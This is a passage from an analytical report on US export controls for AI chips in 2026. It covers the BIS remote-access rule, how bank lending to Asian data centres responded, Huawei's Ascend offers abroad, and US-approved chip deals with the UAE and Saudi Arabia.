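Operators that already supplied such amounts before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS says those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the rule does not define "significant" computing power here, although BIS seems to mean the 12 million threshold. BIS will decide applications case by case. In early December, an operator with ByteDance as its main tenant could not know whether it could keep that tenant.

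ByteDance may be able to keep some of its capacity under an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or videos for users. The computing must be used exclusively for ranking, filtering or suggesting, not for generating new text, images or video, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it, because another passage in the rule's preamble suggests that operators serving recommender systems also need a licence after the 90 days.

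### The extra duty for five countries

BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. The requirement applies regardless of the tenant or the number of chips shipped. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but for these shipments the supplier must report each month on the parties, the destination, and the type and number of chips.

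The exemption for US companies applies only to this country-based duty. WilmerHale notes that the worldwide duty makes no exception for data centres that US companies run. A few invented cases show how the two duties combine when an operator buys new chips:

| Data centre and tenant | Licence because of the country | Licence because of the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Singaporean operator in Malaysia, European tenant | Yes | No |
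| Singaporean operator in Malaysia, ByteDance renting 1,000 H100s | Yes | Yes |
| US operator in Malaysia, ByteDance renting 1,000 H100s | No, but monthly reports | Yes |
| Japanese operator in Japan, ByteDance renting 1,000 H100s | No | Yes |
| US operator in the United States, ByteDance renting 1,000 H100s | No | No |

The last row follows from the definition of an export. The National Law Review explains that chips that stay in the United States have not been exported, so the rule does not cover Chinese companies that rent them there. The Carnegie Endowment had expected these companies to turn to renting in the United States.

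BIS will judge applications for the five countries partly on how well each country's own export controls work and how much it cooperates with US enforcement, according to The National Law Review (2026). This gives Thailand and Indonesia, whose strategic trade laws are unfinished or missing, a reason to strengthen their export controls.

The rule also gives other countries less reason to take on Malaysia's role in rented computing. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five, and BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. Possible consequences include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the US export-control system, and penalties for the foreign companies involved. BIS has not published a test for what counts as tolerating evasion. The threat may still influence governments, because Malaysia introduced its permit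 rule for AI chips in 2025 after the United States threatened it with a tariff.

### Whether BIS may regulate a computing service

BIS may not have the legal power to do all of this. It had advised companies that selling computing power was a service outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act. WilmerHale reads that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new statute, and Congress has not passed one.

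BIS argues that the rule still regulates chips, and calls the new duty "a logical extension" of the existing ban on unlicensed shipments to Chinese-headquartered companies. That argument looks strongest for new sales, where a supplier sends hardware to a data centre, because US law has long made permission for such shipments depend on how the hardware will be used. It looks weaker for chips that are already installed. When an operator signs a lease with Tencent, the hardware stays in place under the same owner, so BIS has to call the lease itself a transfer. WilmerHale adds that, for existing leases, the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

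BIS also claims that some of the renting was already illegal. Its 2023 rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and BIS now says this always included data centres where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. Under this reading, the 2023 rule covers a 1,000-chip data centre that rents 600 H100s to a Chinese company, even though that number is below the new threshold. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in a 10,000-chip data centre exceeds the new threshold but uses less than half of the computing power. BIS invites companies that broke the older rule to report themselves.

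The National Law Review is sceptical of this claim because companies appeared to have permission to rent. If courts accepted the claim, some of the Chinese computing in Malaysia would have been a violation that BIS did not pursue. The computing would still have been displaced, but this would be evidence of weak US enforcement as well as a gap in the law.

The rule's origin adds to the uncertainty. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency's press release, says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. (US agencies now call AI "super intelligence", following an executive order.) WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. But a lender can't treat the rule as void while waiting for a court to decide, because chips lose much of their value within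 the few years a lawsuit might take.

### How a chip rule reached the lenders

For lenders, the rule put at risk both the tenant's payments and the chips that often serve as collateral. Without a licence, the chips may never arrive, and if they do, the operator may have to turn away the Chinese tenant. Anna Wu, an investment strategist, told Bloomberg that the borrower, the tenant and the collateral at such a site now all depend on the same decision in Washington.

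Some lenders had anticipated the rule. In January 2026, The Business Times' *Asia bankers fear US scrutiny of loans involving chips, China* reported that at least nine bankers were privately concerned about financing remote access for Chinese users, though it was legal. One Western bank had declined to finance a Malaysian data-centre operator in late 2025 because of a link to China. JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup accepted the risk, each putting about $120 million into a $2.8 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres for a Malaysian facility whose clients include ByteDance.

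By the autumn of 2026, lenders were asking for protection against this kind of rule. The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*, a Bloomberg report of 18 November, describes chip loans with large termination fees, higher upfront payments and early repayment. GMI Cloud, which rents out computing power, wanted $300 million for chips in a Thai data centre that would serve Tencent. One proposed term would require it to repay everything early if the United States put Tencent on a list of restricted parties.

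After the rule came out, banks extended their checks from single deals to whole loan books. Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three large banks, DBS, OCBC and UOB, asked data-centre clients who uses their chips and for proof that they comply, according to NDTV Profit's *Banks Put Data Center Clients Under The Microscope On AI Chips*. The banks paid most attention to "neoclouds", companies such as Aolani and GMI Cloud that buy chips and lease out the computing power. Standard Chartered and banks in Singapore are telling the city's financial regulator what they find.

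These questions make the lenders more careful about diversion than they were a year earlier. A bank that demands the tenant list before it lends does part of BIS's work, and can do it in countries where BIS has few inspectors. Banks may also refuse projects that the rule doesn't forbid. BIS can license a data centre with a Chinese tenant, but a bank wary of the legal risk may turn the borrower down before BIS has considered the case.

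The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026), published in Pakistan on 4 December, reports that lenders are increasingly barring borrowers from drawing on loans until they hold a US licence. This condition would be the most direct link between the rule and the lending. The article also names Citigroup and JPMorgan among the banks that want stricter protections in Bridge's new loan. Its details on the delayed loans match a Bloomberg report of 26 November, which ran as The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs*. The Bloomberg report doesn't mention the licence condition or name the banks that are hesitating over Bridge's loan. The Pakistani article puts South-east Asia's lending boom at $48 billion, while Bloomberg gives more than $49 billion for all of Asia-Pacific.

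The licence condition is therefore plausible but poorly documented. DBS says its standard terms already include a borrower's promise to comply with domestic and international law, and Katten advises lenders to add export-control checks, wider promises from the borrower and new grounds for declaring a default. Requiring a licence before paying out money for chips would be a small addition to such terms.

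### Loans that had stalled by the end of November

Bloomberg's report of 26 November contains the best evidence on individual projects, but it relies on unnamed people with knowledge of the talks. The borrowers declined to comment or did not respond.

| Borrower | Loan sought | Chinese customer | Lenders' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Some delayed while they made further checks |
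| Aolani | $480 million | ByteDance | Several banks were reassessing the loan |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank declined, others asked more questions |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Tencent | At least one fund declined |

The four loans total about $7.75 billion, and Bridge accounts for 85 per cent of that. The "billions" in the headlines are therefore mostly one loan, which some lenders have delayed but nobody is reported to have refused. Bridge also has customers other than ByteDance, so it would be wrong to count the whole sum as Chinese computing that the rule has stopped.

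The refusal at Digital Halo may matter less to the project than it seems. The loan is "fully underwritten", which normally means that one or more banks have already promised the whole amount and are looking for others to share it. If another bank declines, the underwriters keep more of the risk, but the borrower can still get its money unless the contract lets the underwriters withdraw. GMI Cloud is more exposed because the reports mention no such promise for its loan.

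As far as Bloomberg reported, none of the four borrowers had dropped its project by then. They were waiting, which does not count as moving a project elsewhere. BIS might still license the tenants, and the banks might then lend on stricter terms.

Investors reacted too. DayOne Data Centers, whose biggest customer is ByteDance, put a US stock-market listing on hold, and a consortium involving BlackRock was considering a lower offer for a group of data centres in Asia-Pacific. UOB was trying to transfer the risk on about $1 billion of loans for data centres, infrastructure and other sectors, but the news was slowing the deal. These moves change who bears the losses on existing buildings, or what the buildings are worth. They could make the next project more expensive to finance, but they don't show that any computing has stopped or moved.

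The rule is also only one possible reason for the lenders' caution. A fall in AI shares had already made some of them nervous, and US banks were tightening their terms because they held so much AI debt. BIS blacklisted Megaspeed in the same fortnight, which gave every bank a fresh reason to ask where its clients' chips were. Share prices can't be used to separate these causes, since they reflect expectations for the whole industry. AI stocks recovered for a while in late November, for example, because Nvidia had reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The strongest sign that the rule itself mattered is that all four loans involve a large Chinese customer, although the reporters were looking for such loans.

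### Where the projects might go instead

US cloud companies are the most likely beneficiaries. They can bring chips into Malaysia or Thailand without the country-based licence as long as their suppliers file the monthly reports, and lenders regard them as safe. OCBC says it expects no material problems because the vast majority of its data-centre lending is exposed to the largest US cloud companies. It had already made those loans, so they are not evidence of a shift towards US companies. An example of such a shift would be Microsoft taking over a building in Johor planned for ByteDance, but the early reports describe no such change of tenant.

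If that happened, the project would still go ahead, but the Chinese computing planned for it would not have moved elsewhere. From the US point of view, the new operator would be more careful about oversight and diversion, since the supplier must report its chips every month and its home government can enforce the rules directly. This advantage may not last. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that President Trump has spoken of possible restrictions on data centres that US companies run abroad, although it is unclear what policy would follow.

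Projects might also leave the five countries for places with fewer hurdles. A Singaporean operator with European tenants could avoid the country-based licence by building in Japan or Europe. That would be displacement, but it would put no chips in Chinese hands and could well place the project under stricter environmental rules. An operator with a large Chinese tenant would gain much less from moving, because the duty that depends on the tenant also applies in Japan and Europe.

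Some lenders may have misunderstood the rule's scope. Bloomberg's first report describes a lender to PaleBlueDot AI, a US company that borrowed $255 million for chips in a Japanese data centre to serve the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. Japan is exempt only from the country-based duty, although the report says the new rule does not apply there. At the price per chip in the Aolani order, $255 million would buy up to about 3,600 B200s, more than ten times the number that triggers the worldwide duty. PaleBlueDot therefore probably needs a licence, unless Xiaohongshu uses the chips only to recommend content.

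Bloomberg's reports of 18 and 26 November name no project that had moved to a country outside the five. The analysts they quote mostly expected a slowdown. Gary Ng of Natixis thought AI investment might slow, and Ben Kostrzewa, a trade lawyer, expected the rule to slow the market without stopping it. These forecasts were made in the first ten days. Choosing a new site and securing power for it takes far longer, so the lack of a reported move is weak evidence that none will follow.

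The same reports name no lender that had taken over a loan after another refused it. Private credit funds would be the obvious candidates, because they had been the most eager to finance chips in return for higher interest. But they were also becoming more cautious, and one of them declined the GMI Cloud loan.

PaleBlueDot's own loan comes closest to a case of one lender replacing another, and it happened before the rule. In January 2026 the company was seeking about $300 million, also for chips in Japan that Xiaohongshu would use, but the deal had made little progress after months of work by bankers at JPMorgan. By November, PaleBlueDot had a loan of $255 million. Other lenders may have made the loan after JPMorgan hesitated, but it is unclear from the reports whether JPMorgan eventually joined them, or whether the final lenders checked the Chinese client any less thoroughly.

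A willing lender was enough while renting was legal, but it is not enough under the new rule. If a Chinese bank replaced Citigroup in a loan for Bridge's Malaysian sites, Bridge would still need licences before it could install new Nvidia chips there for ByteDance. ByteDance could not easily pay for the chips itself either, because BIS says the 2023 rule also applies when a Chinese company is the indirect purchaser. A replacement lender could be enough for projects that banks had refused out of excessive caution, but other projects would also need chips from a supplier outside US control.

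## Huawei as the replacement supplier

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company that designs Ascend processors, is the main candidate to replace US chip suppliers. It has offered Ascend chips abroad since at least 2025, but nobody had confirmed a completed export by late August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (2026).

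### The dispute over the AI Diffusion Rule

The claim that controls send buyers to China was central to the dispute over the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025. Until then, BIS had required licences for China and a few dozen other countries. The new rule would have covered the whole world in three tiers, described in *The AI Diffusion Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Eighteen close allies and chip-industry partners could import freely. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect refusal. Most other countries, including India, Switzerland, Malaysia and the Gulf states, fell in between.

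Each country in the middle tier could import up to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, worth roughly $1.25 billion. Orders of up to 1,699 H100s needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. A company could obtain up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027 if it met strict security standards and showed that it was cutting its supply-chain ties with China. A company that wanted this larger allowance would therefore have had a reason to avoid Huawei.

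Malaysia stood to lose the most. CSIS cites a forecast that its data centres would grow from 100 MW in 2023 to about 3,500 MW in 2027, with nearly half of that capacity suited to Nvidia's best AI chips. Fifty thousand H100s need only about 70 MW. US cloud companies could have added more chips under a separate allowance, but that would not have helped a Malaysian operator with its own customers.

Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) notes that Nvidia opposed the rule from the start. The Trump administration later dropped it partly to avoid handing markets to Huawei, according to The Next Web. CSIS thought Chinese companies could not fill the gap in the short term, because Huawei was at least one to two generations behind in chip performance and manufacturing. It worried more that countries that resented the caps would gradually build mid-level AI industries of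 their own, perhaps on openly published Chinese models. Both sides could be right, since Chinese suppliers' lack of orders in 2025 is little guide to their position in 2030.

The AI diffusion rule did not test whether caps on chip exports push countries towards Huawei, because the caps never applied to any country. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule was not formally repealed until the remote-access rule of November 2026. The later interest in Huawei's chips therefore cannot be a response to the caps.

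### A penalty for using the replacement

On the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance on Chinese AI chips. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) explains that the guidance concerns General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to buy, use, finance or service an item if they know that someone has broken US export rules in connection with it. BIS argues that the rules cover Ascend chips because Huawei uses American technology to produce them. If Huawei did so without a licence, a foreign company that later runs the chips may also be breaking US law.

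The first version of the BIS guidance warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could be a violation. BIS removed those words after Beijing protested, according to Bangkok Post's *Huawei seeks AI chip customers in Middle East, Thailand*, a Bloomberg report from July 2025. The guidance still warns of penalties for unapproved use of the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It does not name the newer 950 series, but the same reasoning would apply to any chip Huawei makes with American technology.

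An ordinary export control withholds the restricting country's product but leaves buyers free to buy elsewhere. This guidance makes buying from Huawei instead legally risky, so it should lower the displacement rate. The effect should be strongest on buyers who depend on the United States for other things. A cloud company that also wants Nvidia chips, or a bank that clears payments in dollars, has much more to lose than a ministry with few American suppliers. The press accounts of Huawei's foreign offers describe warnings to buyers but no penalties, so the deterrent so far has been the threat of punishment.

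### Small offers in the Gulf, Thailand and Malaysia

In July 2025 Huawei was pitching the 910B, an older chip, to potential customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. It offered each the low thousands of chips, the Bangkok Post reported. It would not export the better 910C because it had too few, and instead offered remote access to a system of 910Cs inside China. None of these talks had produced a final deal.

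The Gulf offers are the most informative because the buyers were waiting for American permission at the time, so their response helps show whether delay alone is enough to send buyers to Huawei. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had agreed to buy well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips over several years, but BIS had not yet approved the shipments. Huawei was offering a few thousand older chips, which were no substitute for that many newer ones. The Emirati parties showed no interest. Talks with Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority were reportedly advanced, but a year later The Next Web reported no known completed sale, and by then the United States had authorised exports to large companies in both states.

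US officials disagreed about how to respond to Huawei's offers. Some wanted to approve the Gulf deals quickly, before Huawei could lock in customers and later ship them larger volumes. Others argued that Huawei was offering only a few thousand second-best chips, so the United States had time to insist on security conditions. The Gulf states' behaviour in the following year fits the second view better, but it does not rule out the first, which is about later years.

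A plan to use Huawei chips in Malaysia also faltered in 2025. The Next Web reports that a national AI system using the chips was announced, and that the government distanced itself from the announcement after the White House objected. The Bangkok Post calls it a private project for about 3,000 Ascend chips, and Huawei said it had shipped none to the country. The accounts differ on how official the plan was, but both suggest that American pressure had an effect.

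### Malaysia's second look

A year later, Malaysia was considering the 910C as the main chip for a state project worth RM2 billion ($494 million). *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*, a Bloomberg report of 7 September 2026 carried by The Business Times, says a purchase would be the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones. The number of chips was unclear.

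The project is meant to keep sensitive government, military and intelligence data inside the country. *말레이시아, 美 경고에도 화웨이 AI 칩 채택 검토*, a Korean summary of the Bloomberg report by 최, adds that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was uneasy about the US Cloud Act. The law lets American courts and investigators order US technology companies to hand over data even when it is stored abroad. The government had reportedly chosen Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked operator that already worked closely with Huawei on cloud services, to run the project.

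Telekom Malaysia chose Huawei when a Malaysian company could still import Nvidia chips without a licence, in September 2026, so a US refusal did not cause the switch. The Cloud Act is also an odd reason to reject Nvidia. It concerns companies that hold data, and Telekom Malaysia could own and run Nvidia processors without an American cloud company handling the data. Its existing partnership with Huawei may explain the choice better than the law does.

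Wang (2026) reports in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that no decision had become public by 8 September. None appears to have followed. Malaysian security officials planned talks in Washington later that month. 최 reports that the government was also considering another form of tender that would let Nvidia and other US companies compete more directly. In 2025, a similar plan collapsed at about this stage.

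### Two offers in Egypt

Huawei's bid in Egypt is better documented, because Bloomberg obtained the 102-page presentation. According to The Next Web, Huawei proposed to build government AI data centres within 12 months, using 1,408 of its 950-series chips to train models and 600 chips, either 950-series or the older 910B, to run them. Together, the 2,008 chips would have roughly the computing power of a few hundred top Nvidia processors.

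When the US government learned of the bid, the State Department asked Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a rival offer. elDiarioAR's *El frente secreto de la IA* later found no public sign that the three companies had agreed to take part or that Egypt had received a formal American bid. China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Cairo at the start of September. China and Egypt agreed to expand cooperation on AI but signed no concrete agreements, according to Arab News' *Egypt moves to build $1bn AI data centre with Nvidia tech*.

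A week after Xi left, Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200 MW data centre with Nvidia technology. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) presents this as an American win, but the announcement is weaker than the title suggests. Only 20 MW, costing $200 million, is planned for the first three years. The builders are the telecoms group Vodafone, the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric and Cassava Technologies, Nvidia's main partner in Africa.

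An Egyptian data-centre executive told EnterpriseAM that a 20 MW AI data centre costs at least $600 million (*A consortium is forming to take an equity stake*, 2026). The $200 million may therefore pay for a building and only some of the AI chips it could hold. Another executive said in October that Egypt had announced four very large projects with a combined capacity of 400 to 500 MW, of which only about 20 MW was committed.

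The first phase has a committed investor. In November, Vodacom, Vodafone's African subsidiary, confirmed its stake in the joint venture but did not disclose the amount or size, according to Head Topics' *Vodacom Co-Invests in Egypt's First Sovereign AI Data Centre*. Nvidia and the Egyptian government were also preparing a memorandum on AI cooperation, but it was still unsigned and contained no hardware commitment, according to iAfrica's *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups*.

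Egypt has not publicly accepted or rejected Huawei's bid, so Huawei could still win. The Vodafone project is a separate venture that could go ahead alongside Huawei's. The communications minister, Raafat Hindi, has said that the government works with several infrastructure providers at once. Huawei has operated a cloud region in Cairo since 2024. Brazil is already building one AI supercomputer with Chinese partners and another with American ones.

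### How many chips Huawei can spare

In mid-2025 a senior Trump administration official estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips that year. Demand inside China was above one million. The Bangkok Post reported that the estimate left out a stockpile of 2.9 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, which Huawei had obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Each Ascend 910C chip contains two of these dies, so the stockpile would be enough for at most 1.45 million chips, if Huawei could also obtain the memory and do the packaging.

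The evidence for 2026 comes from individual orders and offers rather than production figures, but it suggests that Huawei's output and demand in China have both grown. Huawei was willing to sell Malaysia the 910C, which it would not export a year earlier, and to offer Egypt the 950 series, which was still in limited production. But the Chinese AI company DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's most powerful chips at one site in Inner Mongolia, according to the Russian news agency Prime, which cites Bloomberg. That is 80 times the Egyptian order and 80 per cent of the official estimate for all of 2025.

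Huawei can supply a few showcase projects without much trouble, since 2,008 chips are about 1 per cent of even the 2025 figure. It could not have supplied the Gulf's million chips or the data centres planned in Johor. Huawei's foreign offers would probably have failed the US test of foreign availability on both quality and quantity.

While Chinese demand for AI chips exceeds supply, a chip that Huawei sends to Cairo is one that a Chinese AI company does not get. If the aim of US policy is to limit computing power in China, small sales of Ascend chips to foreign governments help slightly. US officials oppose these sales mainly because they fear that Huawei will repeat in AI what it did in telecoms equipment, where it became the world's largest supplier partly by starting with small shipments to markets that others had neglected. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025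 that the United States "shouldn't take too much comfort" in China's low output.

The November 2026 rule could tighten supply further, because it also restricts contract chip manufacturing. US rules barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei without a licence, so the orders behind the stockpile presumably came under another company's name. BIS had already told firms that make, package or test chips to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip, unless they could show otherwise or its designer had approved or authorised status. The new rule leaves them fewer ways to overcome that presumption, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

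One route that BIS narrowed was a fast track for orders that passed through approved packaging firms. 이 (2026) writes in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. Samsung's contract manufacturing business and South Korean packaging firms may lose work as a result. Holland & Knight warn that Israeli chip designers cannot obtain authorised status and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

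These provisions make it harder for Huawei to build a second stockpile of dies made in Taiwan. They don't affect the dies it already holds, and they have little effect on chips made in China, where the United States limits output by restricting sales of chipmaking tools. Huawei's exports would therefore depend more on Chinese factories as the stockpile runs down.

### Are Huawei's conditions weaker?

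No contract for an exported Ascend chip is public, and possibly none exists, so a comparison has to rely on proposals. The proposal to Egypt raises the most concern about human rights. Huawei is bidding with iFlytek, a Chinese speech and surveillance company, and they offer software that recognises vehicles and people and checks them against a national population database. One slide of examples shows the insignia of China's Ministry of Public Security. Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* notes that both companies have been on the US Entity List since 2019.

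A supplier that includes surveillance in its offer is less careful about surveillance than one that sells only processors. But Egypt could run similar software on Nvidia chips, and The Next Web reports that it is unclear whether the US government would restrict any uses of the technology in its own bid. CSIS's list of the Diffusion Rule's security conditions includes installation reports, staff vetting, record-keeping and protection against model theft. These conditions were designed mainly to keep chips and models away from China, not to limit a buyer's surveillance of its own population. Chinese surveillance technology had also reached the region without any chip restriction. Lee describes years of deals in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, many of them for smart cities and facial recognition.

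The small size of the bids limits the harm to oversight of AI developers. The Diffusion Rule placed the frontier at models trained with 10²⁶ operations. If Egypt's 2,008 chips matched 1,000 H100s, a generous assumption, and ran at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would take about eight years to train one such model. Surveillance needs far less computing power, so the small size of an order is much less reassuring about human rights.

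Whether Huawei is a less secure supplier depends on which foreign government the buyer fears. The State Department says that authoritarian governments can manipulate or control untrusted suppliers. US officials also worry about Malaysia using Huawei equipment to process intelligence that other countries have shared with it, while Malaysia worries about American courts. A buyer that runs its own Ascend chips at home may have more control over its data than if it rented from a US cloud company, but it would lose that control if it accepted Huawei's other offer and used 910Cs in China. Neither Malaysia nor Huawei has published an independent audit of the proposed system that would settle the question.

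### Restriction, price or national control

The table sets each buyer's access to American chips at the time against the best-supported reason for its interest in Huawei.

| Potential buyer | Did Nvidia chips need a US licence then? | Best-supported reason for interest |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, 2025 | Yes, and approval was pending | Little interest reported |
| Saudi Arabia, 2025 | Yes, and approval was pending | Earlier AI work with Huawei, possibly delay |
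| Thailand, 2025 | No | Unknown; Huawei made the approach |
| Malaysia, 2026 | No | National control, existing ties to Huawei |
| Egypt, 2026 | Yes, since 2023 | Few American offers, existing ties to Huawei |

Egypt is the hardest case to classify. The licence requirement may have discouraged American suppliers, but The Next Web reports that these suppliers had never treated Egypt as much of a market, and BIS is not known to have refused a comparable Egyptian project. The Diffusion Rule might have made American chips easier to buy, because its allowance for small orders would have let some Middle Eastern countries that already needed licences import up to 1,699 H100s without one, probably enough to match the whole Huawei bid.

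Price could matter in any of these cases, but the reports contain no figures for comparing Huawei's prices with Nvidia's. One person familiar with Malaysia's thinking told Bloomberg that the government regards its decision as purely commercial. In Egypt, financing may matter more than the list price, because imported equipment must be paid for in dollars and local banks lend mostly in Egyptian pounds. A Chinese state loan could lead Egypt to choose Huawei even if American chips were available.

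Since 19 November 2026, Telekom Malaysia, which has no American parent, has needed a licence for Nvidia chips that it could have bought without one in September. If it chooses Huawei after a refusal or a long delay, the critics' case will be much stronger. Even then, the fact that Malaysia had seriously considered Huawei before the restriction applied would count against that case.

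## Chips for the Gulf states under security conditions

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia wanted far more AI chips than Huawei had offered any foreign buyer. The United States chose to supply the chips under security conditions. Supporters say this policy raised security standards and denied Huawei a rich market. Critics say that allowing the exports, rather than restricting them, moved some of the world's most powerful computing into states with weak political accountability.

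### From licences to the deals of May 2025

Exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to either country since late 2023. BIS presumed that it would deny applications for China, but its terms for the Gulf were milder. It presumed approval there unless the recipient had its headquarters in China or another embargoed country, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023).

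The first large arrangement under this system was between Microsoft and G42, the UAE's leading AI company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser, chairs G42, and the company's past ties to Huawei worried US officials. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat.

Microsoft's partnership with G42 operates under the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which Chavez (2025) describes in *U.S. AI Statecraft*. Despite its name, the contract binds the two companies, not their governments. They must follow US export law, raise security standards and guard against diversion. A joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter, and disputes can go to arbitration in London, with financial penalties. The contract appears to cover only the cloud systems that Microsoft runs inside G42's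 data centres, not G42's other AI projects.

G42 also removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in several Chinese technology companies. Chavez treats these as voluntary steps that the contract did not require. But G42 had a strong reason to take them. According to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, G42's promise to break with Huawei cleared the way for Microsoft's investment. In September 2024 the US government approved chips for a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE, with limits on who could use them.

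The deals made during President Trump's May 2025 visit to the Gulf were much larger. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building the first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE, for OpenAI. A preliminary agreement would reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year, with 100,000 going to G42 and the rest to US companies operating in the UAE.

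The Saudi deals centred on Humain, a new AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. Nvidia was to deliver a first batch of 18,000 GB300 chips, its best at the time, and Amazon's cloud division and Humain would together invest more than $5 billion. None of these announcements granted an export licence, and in October 2025 Chavez reported that the chips for Stargate UAE still lacked approval.

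### What the US authorised and what has been built

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy computing power equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s. BIS had already approved chips for Microsoft and Oracle projects in the UAE. Because of the licence requirement, G42 and Humain waited about six months after the May announcements, but the projects stayed in the Gulf.

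The authorised amounts were small compared with the plans. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that each gigawatt requires roughly 500,000 chips. At that ratio, 35,000 chips would be enough for about 70 MW, or 7 per cent of Stargate UAE.

Construction is easier to follow than chip deliveries. In August 2026 Khazna, G42's data-centre subsidiary, said it had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and would hand over capacity to customers that year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). The buildings could hold about 100,000 chips, but Khazna did not say how many had arrived. Another Abu Dhabi company, Aleria, says its Nvidia systems already serve government bodies and companies in the UAE. It plans to add 28 racks of Nvidia's next-generation systems, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu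 Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI* (2026).

### The list of approved buyers in the UAE

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into the group of countries with the best access to exceptions from US licence requirements. Unusually for a member of this group, the UAE belongs to none of the four multilateral export-control regimes (Squire Patton Boggs, *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, 2026). BIS therefore limited some of the benefits, including licence-free AI chips, to a list of approved buyers.

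The list appears in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It covers UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but state ownership alone does not qualify a company. It also names G42, its cloud business Core42, and eight US companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies can ask to be added, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls this process "undefined". Aleria is not on the list, so it would need a licence for its next systems unless BIS adds it.

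G42 and Core42 lose their place on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. The rule requires them to reapply if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, but does not specify what that would involve.

Replacing the licence requirement with a list weakened the public safeguards. In 2025 G42 needed a licence for a stated amount of computing power, and the Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to it. G42's entry on the list sets no maximum amount, and the July rule adds no special security or reporting duty for the chips G42 receives. Unpublished agreements may still impose such duties. The expiry date gives BIS some power over G42, at least until April.

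The November 2026 rule contains what Holland & Knight describe as a new licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. The requirement seems close in substance to the July arrangement, which BIS had based on a worldwide requirement left over from the Diffusion Rule. When BIS abolished the worldwide requirement in November, it needed a separate one for the UAE.

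A US company must be on the list to qualify for the UAE exception, whereas any company with a US parent qualifies for the Malaysian one. Listed companies must still follow the limit on renting to Chinese customers because, under the July rule, approval does not override controls on how chips are used.

Saudi Arabia has no equivalent list. Morrison Foerster report that the November rule restores the licence requirement for the older country groups. Saudi Arabia was in one of those groups in 2023, so Humain probably still needs licences.

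### Which conditions are public

The terms are only partly public. Some appear in official documents, and others in company statements or reports of what officials planned to require.

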